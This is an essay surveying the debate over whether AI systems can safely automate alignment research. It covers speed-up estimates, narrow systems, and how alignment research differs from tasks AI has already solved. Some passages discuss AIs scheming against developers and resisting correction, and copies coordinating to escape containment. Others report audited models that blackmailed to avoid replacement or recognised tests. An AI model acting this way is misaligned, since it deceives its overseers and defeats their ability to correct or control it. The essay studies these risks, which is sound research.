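The comparison with people assumes that they are stuck because they aren't intelligent enough, but they might instead have put in too little work. One participant in the debate compared alignment to an excavation. Enough people with shovels can eventually clear sand, but more shovels won't help with bedrock. A human-level AI is like a very good shovel, so whether it would get stuck depends on which of these lies underneath. Nobody knows, though the participant thought bedrock more likely.

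The passage is also about aligning a superintelligence, the hardest target, rather than the smaller step of aligning a slightly stronger successor. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes that developers first create AIs comparable to the most trustworthy and competent people alive, then have them solve the remaining problems.

A human-level AI might not stay at that level for long. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky points out that AlphaZero surpassed everything people had learned about the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. He argues from this that AI need not slow down near human ability just because it has nobody left to learn from. But Go has an exact rule for deciding who won, so AlphaZero could learn from every game without a human judge. Alignment research has no such rule, and progress in it could be much slower.

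The claim that people can't trust an AI more capable than human geniuses assumes only that nobody could verify its aims, not that its aims are bad. People who rely on containment could accept this claim and still use the AI, provided it couldn't defeat their precautions. Yudkowsky and Soares make a second argument on the book's website, in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, that would apply even if containment held. They write that people can't tell which proposed solutions to alignment are right.

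### The AI would discover its own motives

Rogero's argument of October 2025 is about what an AI would learn in the course of the work. He starts from the fact that human instructions contain conflicts and ambiguities. Developers could tell an AI to ask a person whenever it met one, but conflicts are so common that it would never get anything done. If they told it to ask only about important conflicts, it would have to judge for itself which ones were important. From there he reasons:

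- An AI that can do alignment research must be good at understanding and reconciling conflicting aims.
- It would spend the equivalent of years studying the motives of AI systems.
- It could apply the same skill and knowledge to itself.
- Its own aims differ from those of its developers, so it would discover the difference.
- It would then have a reason to stop helping and to resist correction.

Rogero was more than 90% confident that an AI capable of solving alignment would probably be intelligent enough to wonder why it should do so. He was less confident, at about 60%, that the abilities Greenblatt had described, together with the speed and wide use of modern language models, could be enough to take over the world.

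An AI that studies other AIs could plausibly come to understand itself, particularly if it works on networks built and trained much like its own. But the argument also depends on the premise that its aims are misaligned. An AI whose aims matched its developers' intentions could examine itself just as carefully and find no reason to resist. Rogero defends the premise by saying that developers can train an AI to be competent but can't train it to be good.

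A misaligned AI might notice that its goals differ from its developers' and carry on working, either because it cares only slightly about the goals they don't share or because it expects to lose if it rebels. But Rogero thinks almost any degree of misalignment gives an intelligent AI a reason to take control from people. Greenblatt thinks it reasonably likely that AIs at this level would not scheme even after they understood their own motives better.

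## Why do others think a modestly superhuman AI would be enough?

Some researchers agree with Yudkowsky that AI could take control from people, but expect it to become very useful for alignment research first. They hope to use a modestly superhuman AI, one somewhat better at the research than the best human experts but still within their understanding. People would align that system, and it would do most of the work of aligning its successors.

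### Research could speed up before AI can take over

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied to *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees with much of it, including that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that little time may pass between weak systems and very strong ones. He disagrees about what AI could do for people in that time.

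Christiano expects AI to improve itself by doing the research and development that people do now, and to get better at this gradually. He reads Yudkowsky as saying that AI would improve itself extremely fast before it made superhuman contributions to anything else, including alignment. Christiano expects AI to start by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes. He argues that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly.

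Speeding up research doesn't determine whether alignment or dangerous AI comes first. If alignment needs 30 more years of work at the present pace and dangerous AI needs ten, making both ten times faster reduces those times to three years and one year, so dangerous AI still comes first. Christiano concedes that faster research doesn't make the problem go away, because if people can't solve alignment, it isn't obvious why AIs would. He claims that self-improvement won't make AI capable enough to be lethal before people get its help with alignment.

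Christiano thinks an AI is unlikely to hide its abilities until it is strong enough to take over. Doing so would leave people with no warning and little help. But developers constantly reward AI systems for impressive work, so training selects against systems that hold back. Before any AI could design molecular machines, others would have done something slightly less impressive. This argument doesn't cover motives. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that, beyond some level of capability, AIs with a very wide range of motives would behave well in training to preserve their influence.

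Christiano also rejects the idea that one AI must stop every careless developer. He thinks aligned AIs could reduce the danger without any single decisive act, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would need for explosive growth. He thinks the first AIs to transform the economy will probably train on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in large projects staffed mostly by people at first. If so, people would not need to trust one brilliant system with a complete plan.

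Christiano states most of these disagreements without arguing for them, and several are forecasts. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* also pointed out that such plans need a system that can do research by itself but isn't yet much more competent than people, and that developers may find it difficult to stop there.

### A first product that is good enough

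Leike proposed the alignment MVP in 2022, while he was at OpenAI. He thought people might not be able to solve alignment completely without help, so he set a smaller goal of building an AI aligned well enough to speed up the research. It wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more things at once. It also wouldn't need access to the open internet, and it wouldn't have to reveal everything it knew as long as it sometimes said something helpful.

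The proposal assumes that research is easier to judge than to produce. Leike finds it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea is promising than to come up with a good one, and he asked what the best of a million ideas from a future language model might look like. Christiano says that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. Leike adds that if people can't recognise a good proposal even with AI help, they won't be able to adopt good proposals from human researchers either.

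But generating many ideas also gives reviewers many chances to be wrong. Suppose ten of a million proposals are good, and reviewers accept all ten along with one in 10,000 of the bad ones. They will accept about 100 bad proposals, so an accepted proposal has only about a 9% chance of being good. Training can make this worse. One reader of *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected that the main problem with outsourcing alignment research is that it optimises for strategies that look promising to a human reviewer. A human colleague may also make a bad idea look good, but hasn't been through millions of rounds of training to win the reviewer's approval.

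Another reader summarised Leike as claiming that people need to align only fairly narrow research models just above human level. That reader thought the outcome might depend on whether such a model could exist without "inner agents", parts that pursue goals of their own, and on whether developers would first build systems that nobody could make safe without new ideas. Leike himself saw a related risk that a system close in design to the MVP might speed up AI progress more than alignment, because much of the daily work of alignment research resembles other machine-learning research. He thought developers would probably automate machine-learning research anyway, in which case the MVP might not change the overall pace.

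By January 2026 Leike was more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* he writes that the job is to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research, and aligned well enough that people trust it more than themselves to do that research well. He argues that people will be able to understand its work because it is in their own field. And if people could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, so could an AI with the same ability.

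Leike's optimism comes partly from measurements of Anthropic's models. In an automated audit, one AI tries to get another to misbehave, and a third judges the result. The first AI might, for example, tell the second that it will soon be shut down unless it harms someone. Leike reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned by this measure than the models released that May, and that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. The rate of one kind of misbehaviour, which included blackmailing people to avoid being replaced, fell to almost zero after his team added training data aimed at it.

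These results suggest that developers can repair a fault once they have found it, but they are weaker evidence about a model that can detect that it is being watched. Leike calls the audit very imperfect, and his team found early signs that models could recognise tests. When the team removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 more suspicious of tests, the model became less suspicious and less misaligned, which is some evidence that it wasn't just behaving well for the auditors.

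Judgement about open-ended research is harder to train. Leike's team spent much of 2025 on "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear test of success, and made little progress. He thinks an automated researcher could get around this by focusing on kinds of alignment research that people have learned to measure. It could also try many things, including some that a person with better taste would have skipped, and check whether the most interesting results replicate.

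A reader replied that clearly defined tasks also involve fuzzy judgement. A model that writes a program for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns deserve attention. Human scientists correct many such mistakes in judgement because different groups make different ones. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same mistake, and repeating an experiment won't reveal it.

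### Trusting an AI with a year of work

In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer distinguishes trusting an AI with unlimited power from trusting it with a limited piece of research. He calls the first standard the "god emperor test", which an AI passes if it could rule the world but would keep democratic institutions in charge. He thinks most people would fail, and recalls a kind and apparently ethical college friend who said he would replace everyone alive with a substance engineered to feel as much pleasure as possible.

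Clymer thinks the first research AI can meet a much lower standard. His plan works as follows:

- Developers train agents on research tasks that would take a human expert about 12 months, and check that the agents follow instructions.
- They ask these agents to build a system that people can trust with 24-month tasks.
- They ask the new system to build one that they can trust with other kinds of work too, such as leadership and diplomacy.
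- After many more rounds, the AIs may pass the god emperor test, although the first ones didn't.

The plan works only if building each successor is a small enough job for the system before it. Let *B*(*n*) be the number of months of expert work needed to build a trustworthy AI for tasks of 2*n* months. A system that can be trusted with *n*-month tasks can then continue the chain if

*B*(*n*) ≤ *n*.

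The 12-month agents can build a trustworthy 24-month system if that takes ten months of work, but if it takes 18, they can't do it as a single task.

A weaker AI also has to be able to judge a stronger one. Clymer suggests having many 12-month agents work together to grade one 24-month agent. The weaker agents could also test the stronger one on questions whose answers only they know, such as forecasts about events that have already happened. This measures forecasting skill well, but nobody has a similar list of correct answers about whether an AI is trustworthy.

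Clymer is optimistic mainly because the AI's circumstances change very little from training to use. To take over, it would have to disobey instructions during a research task much like the ones on which it learned to follow them. He mentions research in which models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also followed them in programming and in other languages. He would trust an AI much less if it were suddenly put in charge of an army, because that situation would be quite unlike anything in its training.

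Critics replied that Clymer assumes part of what he needs to prove. One pointed out that Claude still cheated on hour-long programming tasks, so getting an AI to follow instructions for a year looked more like solving alignment than something people could already do. Another recalled a simulated robot hand that learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because its human graders couldn't tell the difference. An AI might similarly learn to make an alignment plan look sound.

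Clymer concedes that AIs may already be scheming by the time they can do hard research. In a separate exchange, Yudkowsky asked him how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to give good ones. Clymer answered that they could check whether the AI changes its mind in response to new evidence as the most reasonable people would. Reviewers would have to recognise good reasoning without already knowing the right conclusion. The method fails if the AI is only pretending to reason that way, and Clymer thinks preventing this is most of the work left for people.

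### An AI that predicts but doesn't act

Leike and Clymer both expect an AI that carries out research for people. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and colleagues propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) to remove the agency instead. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions about it without having goals of its own. One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. The system would keep track of its uncertainty by considering many theories together:

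P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory).

The sum includes all the theories, so a plausible theory that predicts harm still raises the estimated risk when a more likely theory predicts little. Suppose someone asks how likely a proposed action is to cause serious harm. The risk is 0.1% under a theory with a 70% chance of being right, and 20% under another with a 30% chance. The combined risk is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 20%, or about 6%. A system that used only the more likely theory would report 0.1% and might let the action go ahead.

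Bengio and colleagues want to use a Scientist AI to speed up science, block dangerous actions by other AIs, and help researchers build more capable AIs safely. They consider that last job particularly risky to give to an agent. If the design worked, the system could be very good at research without having any reason to escape, and this lack of motive would be the main safeguard.

The proposal is a research plan that leaves open whether a predictor can become this capable without acquiring goals. Users could also defeat the purpose by repeatedly asking the predictor which action would best achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. The predictor and the user together would then behave much like an agent. Yudkowsky's worry about an AI that only writes plans applies here too.

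### Rogero, Shlegeris and Greenblatt

Rogero's post on the sweet spot is part of *Against Muddling Through*, a sequence that criticises plans to have AIs do most of the alignment work. In the post, he discusses a thought experiment by Greenblatt, who imagined AIs that outperform top human experts in AI development, safety research, philosophy and most other research done on computers. In this scenario, the AIs are almost perfectly aligned with what the company wanted, and they try hard to do the right thing even when nobody can easily check their work.

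Rogero considered this an extreme level of competence, and Greenblatt agreed that controlling such AIs while getting useful work from them would probably be at least challenging.

Rogero told Shlegeris, who hopes to get useful work from misaligned AIs under containment, that he suspected any AI smart enough to solve alignment could also escape and kill people. He wanted to study the subject before arguing the point in detail.

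Greenblatt mainly hopes for aligned AIs that are only just capable enough to take over the research. Rogero objects that people who could align those AIs wouldn't need their help. Whether the objection succeeds depends on how quickly alignment gets harder as AI becomes more capable. Suppose people can solve alignment problems up to difficulty 50 on an invented scale. If aligning a system just above top experts has difficulty 40 and aligning a superintelligence has difficulty 90, people can align the first but still need its help with the second, as Greenblatt's plan requires. If both have difficulty 90, people can't align either, and if both have difficulty 40, they don't need help, as Rogero said.

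Alignment may get harder as AIs become more capable. According to Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, AIs that can reason more powerfully out of their developers' sight are more likely to become "egregiously misaligned", meaning that they strategically deceive their developers and work against them. People can also understand an expert-level system's behavior better than a more capable system's. But Rogero thinks the basic problem is the same at every level of capability, because nobody knows how to give an AI specific goals.

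Their different meanings of "aligned" add to the disagreement.

| | Rogero | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI pursues | Human values in full | The intended aims, in practice, while people defer to it on safety research |
| What happens when it examines itself | It keeps those values even on reflection | It doesn't decide to conspire against people after learning more about its motives and options |
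| Where the method has to work | Mostly on superintelligence too, since it requires a deep understanding of minds | On AIs somewhat more capable than top human experts |

Greenblatt calls his condition on self-examination "mundane reflective stability". An AI could notice that some of its aims conflict and still meet the condition, as long as it kept working honestly. Developers might manage without this stability by aggressively monitoring the AI's thoughts, but he finds that prospect frightening and doubts that it would work for stronger systems. He also requires the AI to make a real effort on open-ended tasks, because an AI that never schemed could still produce careless research.

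Rogero doubts that the weaker kind of alignment is a stable target. One test case in the discussion of his next post, *Intent alignment seems incoherent*, is a programmer who hijacks the channel through which an AI receives its instructions. An AI that obeys the hijacker doesn't seem aligned with its developers' intentions. But to see through such tricks reliably, an AI must understand people and its own situation very well. On this view, any AI aligned in Greenblatt's sense is already capable enough to be deadly if its long-term aims are wrong.

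Another reader asked about a fictional scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his team, in which a system called Agent-3 is misaligned but doesn't plot against its developers. Rogero guessed that Agent-3 doesn't know its own goals well enough, or isn't coherent enough, to see a reason to scheme. He noted that Agent-3 also fails to align its successor, Agent-4. The story illustrates how an AI could be too limited either to rebel or to solve alignment, but because it is fiction, it isn't evidence of how likely that is.

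Greenblatt thinks the kind of alignment he describes is probably hard to achieve, and he doesn't claim that the present course is safe, even if the leading company makes a substantial effort. But he doesn't think that avoiding scheming necessarily requires a major advance in steering AIs. According to Transformer, he has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and large investment in safety. He told Rogero that weaker AIs could add a great deal of labour to the work of aligning the expert-level system. Rogero thinks such partial progress makes powerful AI hardly any safer until people have very nearly solved alignment.

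### What each side has to defend

Greenblatt can accept nearly everything Rogero says about the AI's abilities. But he has to defend the claim that people, with help from weaker AIs, can get a system slightly more capable than top experts to pursue the intended aims reliably enough to take over safety research, even though they can't yet do this for a superintelligence. Leike and Clymer need a similar claim about their own first systems. They also have to show that people can tell when they have succeeded, because a scheming AI and an honest one might produce equally good research for a long time.

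Greenblatt largely agrees with Rogero that an AI able to solve alignment would be dangerous if misaligned, so Rogero has to defend more than that. He needs to show that people can't give even an expert-level AI good enough aims without the deep understanding that would nearly solve the whole problem. He also needs to show that almost any remaining misalignment would give such an AI a reason to take control. An expert-level AI that learned a great deal about its own motives and kept working honestly would be evidence against his view, if people could confirm that it was honest.

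## Can many fast copies of a human-level AI replace a more intelligent one?

People who favour human-level research assistants hope that many fast copies can do much of the work that sceptics think requires greater intelligence. Once developers have trained a model, they can run as many copies as their computers allow, day and night. Carlsmith wants AI labour because making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work in very little time, and human researchers are slow and scarce.

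Redwood Research suggests that AIs about as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people. It recommends against handing over to anything smarter at first, because it considers that speed sufficient and because less capable AIs are easier to control and less able to take power.

Much weaker systems might help too. In the discussion below Clymer's post *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, someone, apparently Greenblatt, guessed that AIs that can do week-long tasks but have no interesting ideas could speed up safety work five to ten times.

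The figure of 30 measures how fast an AI works, and five to ten measures how much sooner the whole job gets done. The difference between them depends on how much work people still have to do.

### How the remaining human work limits the gain

By the formula given earlier, if AIs do a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast as people, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If the AIs work 30 times as fast, the job gets done about 7.7 times faster when they do 90% of the work, but only about 1.9 times faster when they do half.

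| Share of work AIs take over | AIs 10 times as fast | AIs 30 times as fast | AIs that work instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 23 | 100 |

Suppose a project would take people ten years. If AIs do 90% of it at 30 times human speed, their share takes less than four months and the human share takes a year. Doubling the AIs' speed would then save less than two months, while giving them half of the remaining human work would save nearly six.

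If the remaining share is conceptual insight, such as working out which question an experiment should answer, faster programming doesn't shorten it. Developers would need AIs with better ideas, and those may be closer to the danger threshold *D*.

The formula also leaves out the time people spend explaining tasks to the AI and checking its results. If that adds 10% of the original time, the speed-up in the 90% case falls from 7.7 to about 4.3. Insight also may not be a separate share of the work. A reader of Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research expected that some ordinary experiments in the field don't measure what their authors think they measure, and that only conceptual work can reveal which ones. An AI that ran those experiments 30 times as fast would just produce misleading results faster.

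In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* (2025), Dan Braun, who studies the internals of neural networks, estimated how much AI could speed up his own research. He had thought that a tenfold speed-up would require AIs capable enough to pose a very high risk of takeover. He changed his mind after noticing how much time his team spent trying small variations of a method and comparing the results. He expected that the models of June 2025, with another six to twelve months of work on the software around them, would make his research three to five times faster than it had been a year earlier. He thought somewhat better models that were still safe could make it ten times faster.

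Two months later Braun reduced the estimate for his current work to 1.5 to 2 times. His team had moved from toy models to real ones, so experiments took hours, the measurements were less clear, and more of the job was thinking hard about which variation made sense. By the formula, a speed-up of 3 to 5 times requires AIs to take over at least 67% to 80% of the work, while 1.5 to 2 times requires at least 33% to 50%. The estimate fell because the work changed, while the AIs stayed the same. Models have improved since then.

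Computing power sets another limit. In a separate online discussion, one participant imagined employees who spend half their time writing programs and half waiting for shared computers. Making them write ten times as fast raises their output by only about 80%, and extra copies of an AI would have to wait for the same computers. Redwood Research is more hopeful about safety work. It expects extra thinking, relative to extra computing power, to help safety work more than it helps capabilities work.

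### Sand or bedrock?

A commenter replying to Rogero compared alignment to digging through sand that lies on top of bedrock. The commenter expected many small problems first, then fundamental questions, such as how to guarantee that an AI will let people correct it, which may need a rare breakthrough. Human-level AIs could then make rapid progress for a while and stop. The commenter suspected that even understanding a language model's internals might involve such fundamental questions, because a model may be unable to completely interpret another of similar ability, just as one person can't fully understand another's thoughts.

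In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report experiments in which AI agents reduced ten measurable faults, so at least some alignment work can be divided among many copies. The dispute is over how much of the problem is work of this kind.

The commenter who gave the five-to-ten estimate, who may be Greenblatt, doesn't accept that alignment has a single core problem that researchers must solve. He sees it as a long list of ordinary machine-learning projects, each of which makes an AI less likely to deceive its developers. He guessed that a huge amount of this research, done very well at the right time, could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%.

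His critic in the thread asked why, in that case, someone shouldn't spend a billion dollars to hire every available machine-learning researcher now. The commenter answered that much of the work becomes easier once there are powerful AIs to experiment on, and that money alone can't expand the work because its quality is hard to check. The critic accepted this but thought it counted against the plan, because work that is hard to check is also hard to get from an AI that people don't trust. The critic also thought a 90% reduction in risk was too much to expect, since the projects share assumptions and would tend to succeed or fail together.

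Many copies can sometimes make up for a lack of brilliance. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 1% chance of producing the necessary idea, 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of producing it, though somebody must still recognise it among the failures. But if the model can't form the idea at all, more attempts won't help. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of its own time, would ever arrive at a human insight. A human-level AI is much closer to a human genius than a dog is to a person, so the comparison shows that speed has limits, but not whether solving alignment is beyond them.

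The attempts of identical copies are also far from independent. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, points out that copies of one model share its biases. He writes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed with each other. He regards this as a severe limitation of present systems but expects it to ease. Developers can alter a neural network much more freely than a human brain, so AI teams could eventually be more varied than human ones.

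More labour may also go to the wrong problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth claims that most people in the field are "streetlighting", like someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because it is easier to see there. He starts from this claim and doesn't try to prove it. If he is right, AIs that learn from the field's published work and are rewarded for measurable progress could produce much more of the easy research and leave the hard problems untouched.

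In the discussion of his post, Clymer guesses that people would probably be all right if they had a really long time for safety research, because human institutions often correct their own mistakes. This is part of why he is optimistic, since fast AIs of similar ability could provide the equivalent of that time. His critic replied that most groups of people, if told to solve alignment, would at some point decide to do something else.

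### Work that must happen in order

Extra copies help when researchers can divide a job into parts and do them at the same time. They don't help when each step depends on the result of the one before. Soares, in *A note about differential technological development*, illustrates the difference with a simplified model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years:

- 900 person-years divide into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years.
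- The other 100 consist of four lines of work that each take 25 years from start to finish, however many people join in.

If AGI is 26 years away in this model, a discovery that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of divisible work. Soares considers the sequential work the bottleneck, and he expects at most a handful of years to do it after the first rudimentary AGI appears.

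His examples of sequential work are general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's reconstruction of algebraic geometry. He doubts that anyone could have produced either without spending years alone rebuilding the basic concepts. He also thinks fields often grow up around slightly wrong ideas, until a new generation learns enough to see the mistake and is young enough to start again. Alignment might need three such rounds. By contrast, many people could observe an AI's behaviour at the same time.

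One reader objected that theoretical work is unusually sequential, and that engineering can go much faster with more people, as it has in wartime. Another answered that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Once somebody has found the right framework, many engineers could help implement it.

The times in Soares's model are for humans, and fast AIs could shorten them. At 30 times human speed, 25 years of consecutive thinking would take ten months. Developers might also train a new AI instead of waiting for a new generation of scientists, although an AI that learned from the old papers could repeat their mistakes.

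Experiments don't speed up in the same way. Trammell notes that training an AI involves calculations that must wait for earlier ones. More computers allow more experiments at once, but each experiment gets shorter only with better technology, such as faster chips. If experiments take up five of the 25 years and don't get any faster, AIs that think 30 times as fast as people would still need about five years and eight months for the whole line of work.

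Coordination also limits the number of useful copies. A million AI researchers would have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine their findings. Trammell expects them to do this better than people, because new copies start with identical knowledge and can share programs and records without years of education. He still thinks a field can use only so many researchers at any given time, and that economists have barely studied where that limit lies. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and measuring when additional agents stop helping.

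### Speed and numbers also make containment harder

The advantages that make copies useful for research would also help them escape. Vinge argued against Eric Drexler, a writer on future technology who thought people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out, given years of the prisoner's own time. The prisoner is no cleverer than the masters but has more time to think about each of their moves.

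A thirtyfold speedup is far less than a millionfold one, but it still gives an AI 240 hours to think, or six ordinary working weeks, while a guard is away for an eight-hour night. Ten thousand copies at that speed do as much work as 300,000 people on the same shift. If checking work takes a tenth as long as doing it, checking all of it would require 30,000 human reviewers on duty at any time. In practice, developers would have to check samples or use other AIs as reviewers.

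Showing that one copy can't escape therefore isn't enough. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of escaping on any day. If 10,000 copies run for 100 days and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one gets out is about 63%. Real copies would not be independent. If the model is honest, running more copies may add little danger, but if it is scheming, most of the copies may be scheming too. They could divide up the search for a weakness as they divide up research, and a copy that found one could share it with any others it could contact.

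Running many copies also gives the guards an advantage. The copies share the same weights, so catching one trying to escape gives developers reason to stop them all. This works only if the guards recognise the attempt and act before another copy succeeds.

Clymer suggests using a varied group of AIs, so that they become misaligned at different times and can watch one another for signs of misalignment. His critic expects chaos, in which many AIs with slightly unclear goals push one another in directions nobody chose. Variety would reduce the shared blind spots that Trammell describes, but developers would have to test each variant separately.

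If we measure the research threshold *R* and the danger threshold *D* by the ability of a single copy, adding fast copies lowers both, because less capable copies can work together to do the research or to defeat containment. The gap between the thresholds grows or shrinks depending on which falls further, as these invented numbers show.

| Situation | *R* | *D* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy at human speed | 130 | 140 | 10 |
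| Many fast copies, alignment mostly divisible | 110 | 125 | 15 |
| Many fast copies, alignment needs rare insight | 128 | 125 | None |

How the copies work together affects both how capable they must be to solve alignment and how capable they can be before containment fails. If alignment consists mostly of small separate problems, developers can give each one to an isolated copy and erase its memory afterwards. This makes it hard for the copies to plan together and does little to slow the research. Developing a new theory would probably require copies that remember months of work and read one another's notes, which would also give them the best chance of planning an escape.

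## Is alignment like the scientific problems that narrow AI systems have solved?

Some people hope that narrow systems will provide a gap between *R* and *D*. A narrow system is an AI trained for one kind of task, with little ability outside it. A program that predicts protein shapes can't persuade a guard to open a door, however accurate its predictions become. If alignment research were a task of this kind, developers could build a system that was far better at it than people but had no dangerous abilities outside it. Whether they can depends on what made earlier narrow systems possible. The best-known examples come from Google DeepMind.

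### What made the earlier successes possible

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the order of the chemical units in its chain. As Engineer News (2026) describes it, DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of known structures, and could measure its accuracy with a score called GDT_TS. To compute the score, a program lines up the predicted shape with the one that a laboratory measured. It finds the percentage of units that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and takes the average:

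GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4.

If the four percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 99, the score is 83.5. Biologists had agreed on this measure years before AlphaFold. They also ran a regular contest in which entrants predicted structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published, so nobody could win by memorising the archive.

Go has no comparable archive, because no collection of human games could cover more than a tiny part of the game. In his Nobel lecture, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis (2024) put the number of possible positions at 10^170, more than the number of atoms in the universe. AlphaGo and AlphaZero both played against themselves under exact rules, so DeepMind could produce as many scored games as its computers had time for. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, four games to one. The later AlphaZero started from the rules alone.

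AlphaProof looks for mathematical proofs written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel does the checking, so AlphaProof can make a huge number of attempts and learn from the few that the kernel accepts. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. In 2024 AlphaProof helped DeepMind reach the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, though people first had to translate the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, works in a similar way on computer programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions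 become the starting point for more changes.

Hassabis listed what makes a problem suitable for AI: a massive number of possible combinations to search, a clear objective to optimise, and either a lot of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. Alignment certainly has a lot of possibilities to search. The cost of checking an answer also matters, because an objective can be clear and still be slow to measure. A drug trial has a clear objective, which is whether patients recover, but it can take years. That gives three conditions to test alignment against:

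- a clear objective
- plentiful data, or a simulator that can produce it
- cheap verification.

AlphaFold met the last condition only during training, since checking its prediction for a new protein takes a laboratory experiment. Biologists can rely on many predictions without an experiment because new proteins obey the same chemistry as the proteins it was trained on. Alignment researchers would similarly like to develop methods on today's models, whose faults they can study, and use them on stronger ones. But a stronger model may differ in a way that makes those methods fail, for example by recognising that it is being tested.

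### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, 2026) uses Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has a clear test of success, and experts agree about whether an answer passes. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no such test, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

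Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Few people could write down a rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, but almost everyone can tell whether an AI has got it right, so developers can train the AI on people's judgements. Fuzzy tasks are difficult to supervise when human judgement is consistently wrong, because training would teach the AI the same mistakes.

Alignment involves a larger number of fuzzy tasks than research that makes AI more capable, according to Bowkis and colleagues, because developers can measure capability directly but can't safely test alignment by giving a model the chance to do great harm. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results show.

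The parts of alignment research differ a great deal on the three conditions.

| Part of alignment research | Clear objective? | Data or a simulator? | Cheap verification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems about idealised agents | Yes, once somebody has written the statement | Yes | Yes |
| Labelling the internal features of a network | Mostly | Yes | For each label, but not for whether the list is complete |
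| Raising the score on a safety benchmark | Yes | Yes | For the score, but not for what it stands for |
| Judging whether a test result will hold for a stronger system | Yes | Very little | No |
| Choosing what to aim for | No | No | No |

Labelling features is surprisingly close to protein prediction. Researchers can split the activity inside a network into components, called features, and give each one a label such as "legal language". To test a label, they ask someone who sees only the label to predict which new passages will activate the feature, then run the network and count the correct predictions. They have the network, so they can run as many passages as they like. A narrow system might become very good at labelling features.

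Even if every label were correct, researchers still wouldn't know whether they had found the features that matter. In an online discussion of Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research, one participant described the same problem with AI reviewers. The participant can usually check an AI's claim that a theory lacks a particular key idea, but not a claim that nothing is missing.

Researchers can create some of the missing data by training a network to have a particular hidden fault and checking whether a detection method finds it. With enough of these networks, they would have something like the Protein Data Bank, a collection of cases with known answers. But the proteins in that archive occur in nature, and a fault that researchers plant in a network may look quite different from one that develops by itself.

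Improving a safety benchmark score meets all three conditions, and AI agents have already improved some of these scores. Whether the improvement will last in a stronger system is a separate question, for which the objective is clear enough but evidence is scarce. Developers could record how well tests on each model predicted the behaviour of the next one. That would give them a few dozen cases at most, compared with well over 100,000 structures in the protein archive, and none of the cases would involve an AI that had a real opportunity to take over.

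Choosing what to aim for meets none of the conditions, because there is no objective to optimise until someone chooses one. The same is true, on a smaller scale, of choosing which research projects to pursue. Bowkis and colleagues include setting the direction of research among the important fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.

One of Leike's readers pointed out that crisp tasks also involve fuzzy judgements. A participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay gave an example from biology. Published measurements of how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain chemical messengers disagreed; some were near one millisecond and others near ten. Repeating the experiments would have confirmed both numbers, but the participant thought one of them rested on a false assumption that somebody had to notice.

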